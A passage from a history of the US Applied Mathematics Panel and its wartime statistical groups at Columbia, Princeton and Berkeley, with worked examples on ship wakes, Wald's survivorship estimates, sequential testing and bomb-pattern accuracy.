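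Paxson replied that operations research groups existed to solve tactical problems quickly in the theaters of war, and that the NDRC was well equipped for basic long-range developments. That left "a lot of stop-gap problems" between the two, for which the services needed methods or equipment that were "admittedly not perfect" but "very much better than nothing". The sight was one of these problems, and Paxson thought the Panel should routinely do this kind of work.

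Weaver said that the Panel's leaders had been "preaching exactly this same philosophy" for the previous twelve or eighteen months. He was probably sincere, since the Panel's groups often had to deliver imperfect answers to meet a deadline. But sharing Paxson's philosophy had not made the Panel aware of the sight. Paxson had noticed the gap because he worked at a proving ground, where crews tested equipment that was about to be used in the war or already had been.

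Weaver went back to New York convinced that the Panel should do all it could to help Paxson. By July 1944 he wanted Paxson on the staff as the Panel's resident expert on aerial gunnery, and Paxson joined in August, as the Panel was starting its large project on the B-29 bomber. Weaver apparently left the intake procedure as it was, but he had hired someone who knew which problems the Panel was not being asked to study.

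### The speed of Japanese ships

One of the first problems the Navy brought to the Panel was what pattern of torpedoes to fire at a Japanese ship to have the best chance of a hit. A torpedo takes minutes to arrive, so the crew must aim at where the ship will be. If the crew misjudges the speed of a ship crossing the torpedo's path by five knots, a torpedo that runs for three minutes will miss the aiming point by about 460 meters, which is more than the length of any warship. Firing several torpedoes in a spread allows for some error, but to choose the spread the Navy needed to know how fast Japanese ships could go and how sharply they could turn, and it knew neither.

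The Navy had very good photographs of many enemy ships and was already interested in what a wake could reveal. The catalog entry for the University of Texas at Austin's *Ship Wake Study* records that Norman Bel Geddes photographed the wakes of model ships in 1942 and 1943 for a Navy training film on aerial reconnaissance. According to *Naval Photo Interpretation*, wartime observers judged speed mostly from the white water behind a ship. For a given type of ship, a wider, heavier and longer wake meant a higher speed. To estimate the speed in knots, an observer needed pictures of the same type of ship at known speeds, which the Navy is unlikely to have had for an enemy's fleet.

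The mathematicians at New York University knew of a better measure, from work that Lord Kelvin, the British physicist, had done in 1887. Kelvin's lecture, *Ship Waves*, starts with the procession of waves behind a canal boat and goes on to the more complicated pattern behind a ship at sea. The important fact is that in deep water, long waves travel faster than short ones. A wave of length λ moves at a speed of √(gλ/2π), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. The crests directly behind a ship keep a fixed distance from it, so they must be moving at the ship's own speed, V. Setting the two speeds equal gives the distance between crests:

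λ = 2πV²/g

The spacing therefore grows with the square of the speed, from about 38 meters at 15 knots to about 150 meters at 30 knots. Someone with a photograph can measure the spacing and calculate the speed, as long as something in the picture, such as a ship of known length, gives the scale. Because speed depends on the square root of the spacing, a 10 percent error in the measured spacing produces only about a 5 percent error in the speed.

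Rees mentions the cusps along the bow waves, the sharp points on the two arms of the V where the waves that follow the ship meet the waves that spread sideways. The cusps are easier to see in a photograph than the crests in the middle, and their spacing also grows with the square of the speed. Measured along an arm, the spacing is about 15 percent more than the distance between the crests behind the ship, or about 176 meters at 30 knots.

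*British Kinematography* (1953) gives the angle of a wake in deep water as 19°28′ on each side of the ship's track at every speed, so the angle can't be used to find the ship's speed. The angle is constant because a group of waves moves at only half the speed of its individual crests. The waves that a ship made when it was a distance d behind its present position have since spread over a circle that begins at the old position and reaches halfway to the ship. The circle's center is three quarters of d behind the ship, and its radius is one quarter of d. Seen from the ship, the edge of the circle lies at an angle whose sine is one third, which is 19°28′, for every value of d. The spacing of the waves, however, does depend on the ship's speed.

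Kelvin's result applied to a ship on a straight course, but most of the Navy's photographs showed ships turning. Williams says the mathematicians extended the analysis to turns "rather simply", probably by placing the ship's earlier positions on a curve instead of a straight line. The waves from each position spread along the heading the ship had at that moment. The two arms of the wake therefore bend and are no longer mirror images, but mathematicians can still calculate the pattern for any speed and radius of turn.

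The curved track in the photograph shows the radius of the turn, and the spacing of the waves then gives the speed. Dividing speed by radius gives the rate of turn, which the Navy also needed. For example, a ship moving at 30 knots on a circle with a 500-meter radius turns nearly two degrees a second. Each photograph showed a ship's speed only at that moment, so a single picture set a lower limit on its top speed. Many pictures of ships dodging attack would have given a closer estimate.

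The Navy tested the results with a new destroyer off the coast of Maine. Williams reports "extremely good agreement" between theory and observation but gives no figures for the error. An American destroyer was a fair test of a method meant for Japanese ships because the wave pattern is roughly the same for all ships, whatever their shape or size, as The Contact Patch's *Ships make waves* explains. Testing the white-water rule on an American hull would have given much less evidence about a Japanese one.

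Choosing the spread of torpedoes was a separate probability problem, and the Panel's torpedo studies went to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia. Rees credited the wake study and similar cases with having "won over the armed services" to the idea that mathematics could help them. She had good reason to think well of the Panel's work, but this study did have an advantage with officers, who could check it without following the mathematics by running a ship at a known speed and photographing the wake.

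## Columbia: the Statistical Research Group at work

The group that took on the torpedo studies was formed a few months before the Panel. It grew out of two British papers on the mathematics of air combat, which Warren Weaver came to admire while running the fire control section. He "showed and praised" them to officers of the Army Air Forces and the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics until, "in self defense", they suggested that somebody write a less mathematical version.

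In the summer of 1942 Weaver asked Harold Hotelling, a statistician and economist at Columbia University, to help him find a team. Hotelling recommended two former students, W. Allen Wallis, then at Stanford, and Jacob Wolfowitz, who was teaching in New York's public schools. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, the two formed the core of the new group and began by interpreting and extending the British papers.

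Wallis had been looking for war work since the spring. On 1 April he had written to his friend W. Edwards Deming at the Census Bureau, offering to plan a course in the statistics that the war would require. Deming answered on 24 April with four pages on the letterhead of the Army's chief of ordnance. He wanted short courses to teach engineers and manufacturers statistical quality control, the practice of judging a factory's output from samples. The letters led to a training program separate from the Columbia group, which Wallis later considered a major contribution to the war effort. The group came from Weaver's visit to Hotelling, although Fe (2022), in *Gone with the Planes*, treats the letters as its start.

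### People and routine

Most of what historians know about the group's daily life comes from a memoir that Wallis, its director of research, published in 1980, long passages of which are reproduced on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Wallis thought his staff "surely must be the most extraordinary group of statisticians ever organized". He was not impartial, but their later careers support his claim. Milton Friedman and George Stigler won Nobel Prizes in economics, and Leonard Savage, Frederick Mosteller and Abraham Wald became some of the best-known statisticians of the century. Norbert Wiener was a consultant for a time.

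The group recruited through personal acquaintance, and Wallis had known Friedman and Stigler since they were graduate students together in Chicago. This produced a mix of statisticians and economists. Guglielmo (2008), in *The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II*, describes the economists there as working on whatever problems the armed services brought. Both professions were used to incomplete data and to questions from outside mathematics, which probably made them easier to recruit than the pure mathematicians whom Mina Rees had trouble persuading.

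Wald was the strongest mathematician in the group. He was born in 1902 in what is now Cluj, Romania, and began as a pure mathematician in Vienna, where he took up statistics in the 1930s. He lost his position in Austria because he was Jewish, and emigrated to the United States. When the group began its secret work he was still an enemy alien, so he had no right to see restricted papers, including his own. Hotelling recalled a joke, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Abraham Wald*, that somebody should snatch away each page as Wald finished it and never show it to him again. A federal court solved the problem by hearing his citizenship case long before its turn and making him a citizen.

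About 30 young women did the computing, most of them mathematics graduates of Hunter College or Vassar. When there was little urgent work, they computed general statistical tables, some of which the group later published in a book. Rees worked in Weaver's office and never belonged to the group, although Casselman suggests in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that she was the only woman on its scientific staff.

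The group carried out hundreds of analyses. Its members worked out how to inspect rocket fuel and how to set proximity fuzes so that artillery shells burst at the best height above enemy troops. They also studied range finders, stored food, heat-resistant alloys, the spread of mustard gas and tests of clothing. Wallis remembered that one problem led to another, and that the staff sometimes reused a method on an unrelated problem. If Casselman has understood Wallis correctly, the group usually answered the question the client had asked and hardly ever advised on how to use the answer.

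Wallis ran the office cheaply. One senior member was still complaining decades later that the administrative assistant had told him to save paper by writing equations on both sides of each sheet. Wallis also quoted a joke about a rumor that people outside were having a war and running short of Coca-Cola, which suggests how distant the fighting seemed.

At lunch the staff did puzzles. In one, eleven of twelve coins weigh the same, and the solver has to find the odd coin, and say whether it is heavy or light, in three weighings on a two-pan balance. There are 24 possible answers, since any of the twelve coins could be heavy or light. Each weighing can end in three ways, so two weighings can separate at most nine possibilities. The first weighing must therefore leave no more than nine, and only putting four coins on each side guarantees this, because it always leaves eight. The choice of the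 second weighing depends on the result of the first. Much of the group's paid work had the same form, because shells and test flights were expensive and the client wanted to learn as much as possible from a few of them.

Saunders Mac Lane and Hassler Whitney worked on fire control in a separate Columbia group, the Applied Mathematics Group. It dealt mainly with the geometry and mechanics of aiming. The Statistical Research Group usually dealt with probability and sampling, though Wallis's staff there also calculated pursuit curves, the paths that a missile or torpedo follows if it keeps heading for a moving target. A third organization, the Columbia University Division of War Research, prepared the Panel's final volumes for the printer, according to a note in them by the National Defense Research Committee.

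### Eight guns or four

The first new problem the group studied with the British theory was which guns a fighter should carry to attack a bomber from behind. It could carry eight .50-caliber machine guns, which fire half-inch bullets, or four 20 mm guns, which fire fewer but heavier shells. Ordinary tests could measure each gun's accuracy, rate of fire and damage per hit. But neither gun was better on every measure, and officers could not tell from the tests how much extra damage per shell would make up for firing fewer shells.

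Leslie Cunningham had thought about this kind of choice before the war, when he taught ballistics at the British air force's armament school at Eastchurch. In November 1937 he sent the Air Ministry a paper on a mathematical theory of combat. He wrote that older theories of gunnery considered one side firing at a passive target, while his covered the "simultaneous exchange of fire between two opposing forces". From 1940 he headed the Air Warfare Analysis Section, and its first two reports were the papers that impressed Weaver.

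Cunningham used the specifications of the weapons, along with assumptions about damage and about how each side approached or withdrew, to calculate which side would probably win. A designer could then compare two sets of guns by the likely outcome of the fight.

A much simpler duel than Cunningham's shows the principle. Suppose that the fighter lands fatal hits on the bomber at an average rate of *a* per second, and the bomber lands fatal hits on the fighter at a rate of *b* per second. If both rates stay constant and the two fight until one goes down, then

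fighter's chance of winning = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The rate *a* is the product of the number of rounds fired per second, the fraction that hit, and the chance that a hit is fatal. This chance is the bomber's vulnerability to that kind of round.

With round figures of 800 rounds a minute for a .50-caliber gun and 600 for a 20 mm gun, the eight guns fire about 107 rounds a second and the four fire 40. Let 2 percent of the rounds hit in either case, and let the bomber's rate *b* be 0.1. These numbers are invented for illustration, and so are the vulnerabilities here:

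| Guns | Chance that a hit is fatal | Fatal hits per second (*a*) | Fighter's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight .50-caliber | 1 in 20 | 0.107 | 52% |
| Four 20 mm | 1 in 10 | 0.08 | 44% |
| Four 20 mm | 1 in 5 | 0.16 | 62% |

The better choice changes between the second and third rows, although only the vulnerability differs. A stronger or weaker bomber would change all three percentages but not which guns were better. Accuracy also does not affect the choice, provided it is the same for both kinds of gun. In this simple version, an officer needs to know only whether a 20 mm hit is more than about 2.7 times as likely to be fatal as a .50-caliber hit.

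The group's real calculation had more uncertain quantities. The researchers first listed what they needed to know: the nature of the combat, the armament on both sides, the accuracy of the guns and how much it varied, the ammunition, and the vulnerability of the airplanes. They then discussed the list with experienced officers, "at very considerable length", according to Weaver. Many of the true values were unknown, so the researchers chose estimates that everybody agreed were "almost certain to bracket the true values" and calculated the results across that range.

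The Statistical Research Group compared eight .50-caliber guns with four 20 mm guns under five assumptions about vulnerability. Four of the assumptions favored the .50-caliber guns. Under the fifth, the 20 mm guns had a 20 percent advantage in securing a favorable outcome of the duel.

The 20 mm guns were the worse choice under four of the five assumptions, but nobody had shown that the five were equally likely, so this count did not decide the matter. If the fifth assumption was true, the 20 mm guns were the right choice. Weaver called the study "necessarily inconclusive". He valued it anyway because it made clear what information would settle the question and supplied the method for using that information.

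Before the study, an officer could have ordered tests of accuracy, rate of fire, tactics or a dozen other things, and most of the results would not have changed the decision. The study showed that the bomber's vulnerability could change it. Gunners could measure that vulnerability by firing both kinds of round at airplanes on the ground, which was much cheaper than staging mock combats, and the researchers could then put the result into the calculation they had already built. In one of its reports, the group made the same argument for the theory in general, writing that the theory could suggest how to get "the most information with the least experimenting" when planes, pilots and scientists were scarce.

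The ranges were the weak point. If the officers were all wrong in the same way, the true value could lie outside the range, and the calculation would not reveal the error. Cunningham's section in Britain was better protected because it worked closely with scientists in the field, who could send back fairly reliable combat data, and it could correct its assumptions as the data came in. The researchers in New York had to rely more on what officers told them.

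### The planes that did not return

Enemy bombers crashed or flew home, so their vulnerability was difficult to study, but the holes in the Army's own returning bombers could be counted. Wald's memoranda on vulnerability date from about 1943. The Center for Naval Analyses made them public in a reprint, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). They deal with American planes under enemy fire, so they could not be used to determine which guns fighters should carry, and there is no sign that the group did the work for that purpose.

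The holes could be counted only on the planes that returned. Wald devised a method to infer some of what happened to the others. His first example has 400 planes on a mission. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The remaining 20 are missing, and nobody knows how many hits they took.

Let *q* be the chance that a plane survives a hit, and assume for now that it is the same for every hit. A plane then survives two hits with probability *q*², three with *q*³, and so on. Wald imagined that the enemy had fired harmless dummy bullets, so that every plane came home and could be counted. If *b* planes would have come home with two holes in that case, then with real bullets only *bq*² come home. Mission records give that number as 20, so *b* must be 20/*q*². The same reasoning works for every number of hits. All 80 planes that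 did not return unhit must appear somewhere in the count, which gives the equation

32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

Wald wrote the equation with each number divided by 400, which does not change the solution. The left side gets smaller as *q* gets bigger, so there is only one answer between zero and one, and trial and error will find it. The left side is about 90 at *q* = 0.8, which is too large, about 72.2 at 0.9, which is too small, and 80.0 at 0.851. The chance of surviving a hit is therefore about 85 percent, and the chance of being brought down by one is 14.9 percent.

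Putting 0.851 back into the equation shows where the missing planes belong:

| Hits | Planes that returned | Chance of surviving that many hits | Planes in the dummy-bullet count | Missing planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 1 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.851 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.724 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.616 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.524 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.446 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
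| Total | 380 | | 400 | 20 |

The last column refers to the hits a plane would have taken if it had kept flying, so a plane in the row for two hits may have gone down after the first. Wald also worked out that about 12 of the 20 losses came from the first hit, 5 from the second, and 3 from later ones. The missing planes actually took about 32 hits. The returning planes took 102, for a total of 134, and 20 losses divided by 134 hits is again 14.9 percent.

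Wald gave a second example to distinguish the overall loss rate from the chance that a hit brings a plane down. In it, 20 percent of the planes are lost instead of 5 percent, but the chance of loss per hit is 13 percent, slightly lower than before. Losses are higher because the enemy hits the planes far more often. A commander who looked only at losses might order more armor when a different route or altitude would be the better remedy.

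#### What the answer assumes

For these examples, Wald explicitly assumed that the mission was representative, with no sampling error, and that earlier hits did not make the next one more dangerous. The calculation also requires that enemy hits brought down every missing plane and that no plane took more hits than the most heavily damaged survivor, which in this case had five.

None of these is quite true, and their effect can be estimated. If 5 of the 20 planes had run out of fuel or lost an engine to mechanical failure, the equation would have 75 on the right side, and the chance of loss per hit would fall to about 12 percent. Chance also matters with so few losses. Another mission with the same risks might easily have lost 16 or 24 planes, shifting the estimate by two or three percentage points. Casselman rightly says that the third decimal place in 0.851 means nothing with data this coarse.

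The assumption about earlier hits is the most doubtful, because a plane that has already lost an engine is more likely to crash if it loses another. Wald dropped it in his next memoranda and assumed only that each hit is at least as dangerous as the one before. Many combinations of probabilities then fit the same records, but he could still calculate the worst case. A plane's chance of surviving one hit is at least 85 percent, and the lower limits for two, three, four and five hits are 72, 52, 28 and 9 percent. If all hits are equally dangerous, the chances of surviving two to five hits are 72, 62, 52 and 45 percent.

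The lower limit on the chance of surviving five hits comes from the worst case, in which all 20 missing planes fell to their fifth hit. Then 22 planes took five hits and 2 came back, which is 9 percent. So the records narrow the estimate a good deal for planes with one or two hits and very little for planes with five. Wald could also calculate an upper limit, and so narrow the range, if an analyst knew roughly how much each hit weakened a plane, for example that the chance of surviving each hit was always between 80 and 90 percent of the chance of surviving the one before.

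Fe sees this as an early case of what economists now call partial identification, in which a researcher reports the whole range of answers that the data and the stated assumptions allow. The group's study of the guns was similar, in that the researchers kept track of what they did not know and worked out whether it affected the answer.

#### Where the armor should go

Wald is famous for a simpler version of this work. In the popular story, the Air Forces noticed that returning bombers had most of their holes in the fuselage and planned to put armor there. Wald told them to put it around the engines, because planes hit there had not come back.

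Casselman looked for evidence for the story and found little. Wallis's memoir has two short, vague references to the vulnerability work, and neither mentions Wald. Of the eight memoranda, five estimate the chance of surviving a given number of hits, and only one deals with the different parts of a plane. Wald nowhere advised the military what to do. After Casselman published his article, the statistician Stephen Stigler, George Stigler's son, pointed him to a note that Wallis published in 1980. Wallis wrote there that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald assumed, "on good evidence", that hits in combat fell evenly over the plane. The main idea of the story is therefore sound, but the evidence for the officers' mistake is one man's recollection 37 years later, and nobody has documented the advice about the engines.

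Suppose that a bomber's engines make up 20 percent of the area it presents to the enemy but have only 10 percent of the holes on returning planes. If hits fall evenly, the engines received 20 percent of them, so half the expected holes are missing. The chance of surviving an engine hit is then half the average of about 85 percent, or about 43 percent, so 57 percent of engine hits are fatal. The rest of the plane makes up 80 percent of the area and has 90 percent of the holes, so only about 4 percent of hits there are fatal. Armoring the areas with the most holes would therefore have protected the wrong part of the plane.

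This calculation depends heavily on hits being spread evenly. If enemy fighters had learned to aim at the cockpit, or attacked mostly from behind, some parts would have taken more hits than their area suggests, and an analyst would have misjudged how dangerous hits on those parts were. Wallis did not say what Wald's good evidence was. The military later found the method useful, since analysts applied it to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars, according to the publisher's notice for Wald.

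### How the sampling question reached Wald

Sequential analysis, the group's most influential work, also began with a client who could not run many tests. Wallis had calculated that the Navy would have to fire thousands of rounds in an ordnance experiment. An officer remarked that somebody "wise and experienced" who watched the firing would often know after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that a new weapon was much better or much worse than the Navy had hoped. He asked whether there could be a mechanical rule for stopping early. Conversable Economist calls him an Army general, but in the other accounts the question came from the Navy, which fits better with the ammunition being the Navy's.

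Inspectors already stopped some tests early. Suppose the rule is to test 1,000 shells from a batch of 50,000 and reject the batch if 5 fail. If the fifth failure comes at the 400th shell, there is no reason to fire the other 600, because the batch is already rejected. Inspectors felt they should also be able to stop earlier, when the failure rate was clearly very high or very low. But a few early failures can make a good batch look bad, and an inspector who checks after every shell has many chances to be misled by luck. The Navy wanted to know whether stopping this way was legitimate, and exactly when to do it.

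Wallis discussed the question with Friedman, who had joined the group in 1943. A standard test is designed to be the best possible for a fixed number of rounds, *N*. The two men noticed that even this test improved if the inspector could stop once the result was certain. They suspected that a test designed for early stopping from the beginning might be better overall. It would be a little worse than the standard test if the inspector fired all *N* rounds, but it would usually end much sooner, and the rounds saved would more than make up for the loss.

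Wallis and Friedman made some progress and then had to decide whether to keep the problem. Wallis recalled discussing it as they walked down Morningside Drive from the office to their apartment. Friedman thought the idea might well be bigger than any that either of them would have again, and was fairly confident that they could work it out. Wallis doubted that his own mathematics was good enough. They also knew that they could not expect much credit if they gave the idea away. They decided to give it to someone more expert, because it might matter to the war and they would be slow.

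They wanted Wald's help but needed permission even to talk to him, because his time was "too valuable to be wasted". He was unenthusiastic at the first meeting. The next day he telephoned to say that the idea was logical and worth investigating, but that he expected tests of this kind to be less powerful than existing ones, meaning less likely to detect a real difference. The day after that, he called again to say that he had found that such tests existed and were more powerful, and that he could tell them how to make one.

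The story comes from a letter that Wallis wrote in 1950 and reprinted in his memoir. Wald died in an airplane accident in India that year, before he could write an autobiography. Wallis had a stake in how people remembered the discovery, but he credits Wald with the mathematics and claims only the question for himself and Friedman, which is some reason to believe his account.

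## Princeton and Berkeley: two other ways to run a group

Wallis could give the sampling question to Wald because Columbia had a manager and a first-rate mathematician in the same office. At Princeton and Berkeley, well-known mathematical statisticians led the groups, Samuel Wilks at Princeton and Jerzy Neyman at Berkeley. The two had known each other since before the war. In the spring of 1937, when Neyman was teaching in London, Wilks organized a six-week lecture tour of the United States for him, according to *Jerzy Neyman*, a memoir by Neyman's student Lehmann (1994).

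Of the Panel's 194 studies, 53 dealt with probability and statistics, and bombing took more effort than any other subject in that field. The bombing work began in 1942 with a small study for the Armament Laboratory at Wright Field, an Army Air Forces center in Ohio, which wanted a device for spacing bombs. By the end of the war, according to the National Defense Research Committee's report, three groups were spending most of their effort on nineteen bombing studies. These were Wilks's group, Neyman's group, and a bombing group at Columbia, separate from Wallis's, in which the astronomer Jan Schilt directed the computing of tables.

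### Wilks at Princeton

Wilks's contract covered weather forecasts, guided missiles and minefield clearance as well as bombing and naval gunfire. He left the bombing research to J. D. Williams, who had written reports for Schilt's group in New York until at least June 1944, so some of Princeton's bombing work probably began in Schilt's group.

Princeton had a second wartime organization, the Fire Control Research Group under Merrill Flood, where John Tukey worked. Flood also held a Panel contract to coordinate the B-29 project. His organization overlapped with Wilks's group, which wrote at least one paper, on dropping bombs onto other airplanes, under Flood's contract.

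Wilks led a contract group, sat on the Panel's executive committee, served as a technical aide and edited the final volume on statistics. J. D. Williams was also a technical aide and wrote the part of that volume on bombing.

This arrangement saved time, because the committee could ask Wilks on the spot whether his people could solve a problem and when they would be free. It also allowed Princeton's leaders to help choose their own work and then write the official account of it. The account is candid in places. Wilks admitted that some of the research on bombing, his own group's main subject, was wasted. He does not say in his preface whether he stepped aside when the committee discussed Princeton.

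### How many bombs hit the target

American heavy bombers usually dropped their bombs in formation at nearly the same moment, so the bombs fell in one large pattern and a single aiming error moved the whole pattern. In one study, the Princeton group examined what proportion of the bombs would land on a target, given the size of the pattern and the usual aiming error, and how much this proportion would vary from one attack to the next.

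Earlier studies had treated the pattern as a neat rectangle with the bombs spread evenly across it. Real patterns were ragged, so the researchers used the records of a large number of past operations. For each attack they had the distance by which the center of the pattern missed the target and the proportion of bombs that hit. From these they worked out the range of results that went with each size of miss. They then assumed that the misses followed the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution, and combined the two parts:

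P(*H*) = 1 − ∫ G(*H* | *r*) dQ(*r*)

Here P(*H*) is the chance that at least a proportion *H* of the bombs hit. Q(*r*), which comes from the normal distribution, is the chance that the pattern's center misses by no more than *r* feet. G(*H* | *r*), which comes from the records, is the chance that less than a proportion *H* of the bombs hit when the center misses by exactly *r* feet. The integral adds up the chances of failure over all possible miss distances.

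The report of the National Defense Research Committee gives results for a circular target with a radius of 500 feet and a pattern covering 3 million square feet:

| Average miss (feet) | Average share of bombs that hit | Share that half of attacks exceed | Share that the best tenth of attacks exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% | 52% |
| 500 | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 14% | 36% |
| 1,500 | 9% | 2% | 30% |
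| 2,000 | 6% | 0% | 24% |

Even with perfect aim, only about a third of the bombs hit the target, because the bomb pattern was nearly four times as large as the target circle. With an average miss of 1,500 feet, 9 percent of the bombs hit on average, but half of the attacks put 2 percent or less on the target. A few good attacks produced most of the hits. A planner who used only the average would have expected a moderate result from each mission, when the most likely results were very few hits or a great many.

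Sending more formations made the result more reliable. With an average miss of 1,000 feet, at least one in ten attacks by a single formation put practically nothing on the target. Three formations aiming separately would together put at least 7 percent of their bombs on it nine times in ten.

The doubtful assumption was that misses followed a normal distribution. J. D. Williams wrote that nearly every kind of bombing, in practice and in combat, produced too many large misses to fit one. He recommended treating the misses as a mixture, with three quarters or more from one normal distribution and the rest from a much wider one. If one miss in ten comes from a distribution five times as wide, an analyst who fits a single normal curve to all the data will estimate the density of bombs at the center of the target at a third of its true value. The Princeton tables have the same weakness, since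 a few wild misses raise the average miss and make ordinary attacks look worse than they were.

The study appeared in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. A second study, published that October, used records from the last year of the Eighth Air Force's operations in Europe to estimate how altitude, type of airplane and size of formation affected accuracy. According to its equation, flying 10,000 feet higher increased the average miss by only about 14 percent if the other factors stayed the same. Commanders could have used this result while the bombers were still flying over Germany, but the method needed a long run of combat records.

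Princeton had a quicker method for problems without such records. The Army Engineer Board wanted to know whether bombers could clear a path through a minefield for tanks. The group drew 50 stencils, each showing where one airplane's bombs might fall, and placed them on a map of a minefield, offset by randomly chosen aiming errors. After placing several stencils, someone looked for the best path and measured how much of it was clear. The group repeated the experiment 30 times for each set of conditions and found that clearing a path would take a very large number of bombs.

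Wilks wrote that a formula for this problem was possible but would have required a prohibitive amount of computing. Once the group had set up the experiment, clerks could run it. Statisticians now call this kind of calculation a Monte Carlo simulation.

### Neyman's laboratory

Neyman was born in 1894 to a Polish family in the Russian Empire. In the early 1930s he and Egon Pearson, a British statistician, rebuilt the theory of statistical tests. They distinguished two errors, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. They fixed the chance of the first error and looked for the test that made the second as unlikely as possible. This made choosing a test a mathematical problem with a definite best answer. Lehmann describes Neyman's view that statistics should guide action rather than produce beliefs, which suited his work advising an air force.

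In the fall of 1937 Neyman received an unexpected offer from Griffith Evans, the chairman of mathematics at Berkeley. He accepted the following April, partly because Berkeley had no statistics program, so he could build his own, and partly because war threatened Europe. Evans later sat on the Panel's executive committee, which gave Berkeley a representative there too. But he did not run the laboratory, and it must have been hard for him to attend weekly meetings in the East from California.

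Neyman founded the Statistical Laboratory soon after he arrived. *A Brief History of the Statistics Department of the University of California* (Speed, Pitman and Rice, 2012) describes how he found his two main assistants. In 1939 he hired Elizabeth Scott, an astronomer who had been sitting in on his course. Evelyn Fix, a high-school mathematics teacher who had come to Berkeley for a summer session, joined as a technical assistant in 1941. Research on bombing patterns soon became the laboratory's main work.

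The laboratory depended heavily on Neyman, who in 1945 was still the only Berkeley faculty member in statistics. Scott, Fix, Mark Eudey and Erich Lehmann all worked on its wartime reports and finished their doctorates after the war. The number theorists Derrick and Emma Lehmer also took part.

One of the laboratory's problems was how large a bomb pattern should be when the target area contains many important points, such as the separate buildings of a factory. If *N* bombs fall at random over an area *A*, and each destroys everything within a small area *a*, a point inside the pattern is hit with probability

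1 − (1 − *a*/*A*)^*N*

In an invented example, 100 bombs each destroy 2,000 square feet. If they are spread over a million square feet, they have an 18 percent chance of hitting a given point in that area, and over half a million square feet the chance is 33 percent. But a smaller pattern is more likely to miss the point altogether when the aim is bad. The Berkeley researchers accounted for aiming error and looked for the pattern that gave a good chance of destroying a point at the corner of the target area, the hardest place to reach. They also solved the problem of hitting as many points as possible in one attack, which can have a different answer. For both problems they supplied charts that analysts could use to find the best dimensions.

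Derrick Lehmer built a machine to estimate how well bomb patterns would hit targets with irregular outlines. A film projector threw an image of a bomb pattern through an opening cut in the shape of the target. The film had 1,500 frames, each showing the pattern displaced by a different random error of aim. A photoelectric cell either measured the light that came through, to give the average proportion of bombs on the target, or counted the frames that were not blank, to give the chance of at least one hit. The Princeton group had studied minefields by laying stencils on a map, and Lehmer's machine did the same kind of experiment much faster. Shortly before the war ended, there were plans to build several more at Wright Field.

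The laboratory also used records of American and British raids on German industry to estimate the chance that one incendiary bomb would start a serious fire in a section of a building enclosed by fire-resistant walls. Narrow sections burned much more easily than wide ones. For sections of medium height under combustible roofs, the estimate for the Americans' main fire bomb was 100 percent in narrow and medium-width sections and 20 percent in wide ones. Several of the estimates are exactly 0 or 100 percent, probably because they were based on very few cases.

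The researchers tentatively concluded that loads of only incendiaries were generally best and that mixing them with explosive bombs was worst. The conclusion about mixed loads is weak because they had largely left out the damage that explosives do to water mains and firefighters. The final reports on this work date from September 1945.

### Spacing a string of bombs

Bomb spacing, the subject of the original request from Wright Field, is an example of a problem the universities shared. A bomber can drop its bombs one after another in a line. If they fall close together, a single aiming error can make them all miss. Wider spacing makes the line more likely to cross the target, but the target may lie in a gap between two bombs.

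There are two kinds of error. The error of aim moves the whole string, and scatter moves each bomb away from its place in the string. Scatter is independent from bomb to bomb, but all the bombs share the error of aim, so nobody can simply multiply their separate chances of missing. The calculation therefore has three steps:

1. Suppose that the center of the string misses the center of the target by *X* along the line of flight and *Y* to the side. For each bomb *i*, find the chance *h*ᵢ(*X*, *Y*) that scatter carries it onto the target.
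2. For that same *X* and *Y*, multiply the chances that each bomb misses. One minus the product is the chance that at least one hits.
3. Average the result over all the errors of aim, weighting each by its probability density *p*(*X*, *Y*).

In a single formula for *n* bombs, this is

P = ∬ *p*(*X*, *Y*) { 1 − [1 − *h*₁(*X*, *Y*)] [1 − *h*₂(*X*, *Y*)] … [1 − *h*ₙ(*X*, *Y*)] } d*X* d*Y*

A simplified case that ignores scatter needs only a table of the normal distribution. The target is a long road 50 feet wide, and a bomber flies straight across it, dropping four bombs. The error of aim along the line of flight has a standard deviation of 200 feet.

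With a spacing of 50 feet, the outer bombs fall 75 feet from the center of the string. Each bomb hits if it lands within 25 feet of the middle of the road, so one of them hits whenever the center of the string lands within 100 feet of it. That distance is half a standard deviation, so with normally distributed errors this happens 38 percent of the time. If all four bombs fall together, they must land within 25 feet of the middle of the road, which happens 10 percent of the time.

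| Spacing (feet) | Chance of at least one hit | Average number of hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 25 | 25% | 0.39 |
| 50 | 38% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 34% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 24% | 0.24 |

Without scatter, the best spacing for getting at least one hit is exactly the width of the target. Smaller spacing wastes bombs on ground that another bomb already covers, and larger spacing leaves gaps.

The last column shows why the researchers had to ask the client what counted as success. Dropping all four bombs together gives slightly more hits on average, because a lucky drop gets four hits at once. Spacing them 50 feet apart reduces the average number of hits by about 4 percent but makes the mission nearly four times as likely to cut the road. J. D. Williams thought that officers were better at choosing a realistic tactic and scientists at choosing the measure of success, and that "they need each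 other more than either usually thinks".

The integral has no simple solution when there is scatter and the target has limited length. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had worked out the case of very long targets and asked the Panel to work out the other cases. This became the Panel's most laborious computing task, which Schilt's group did mostly on IBM punched-card machines and partly on hand calculators.

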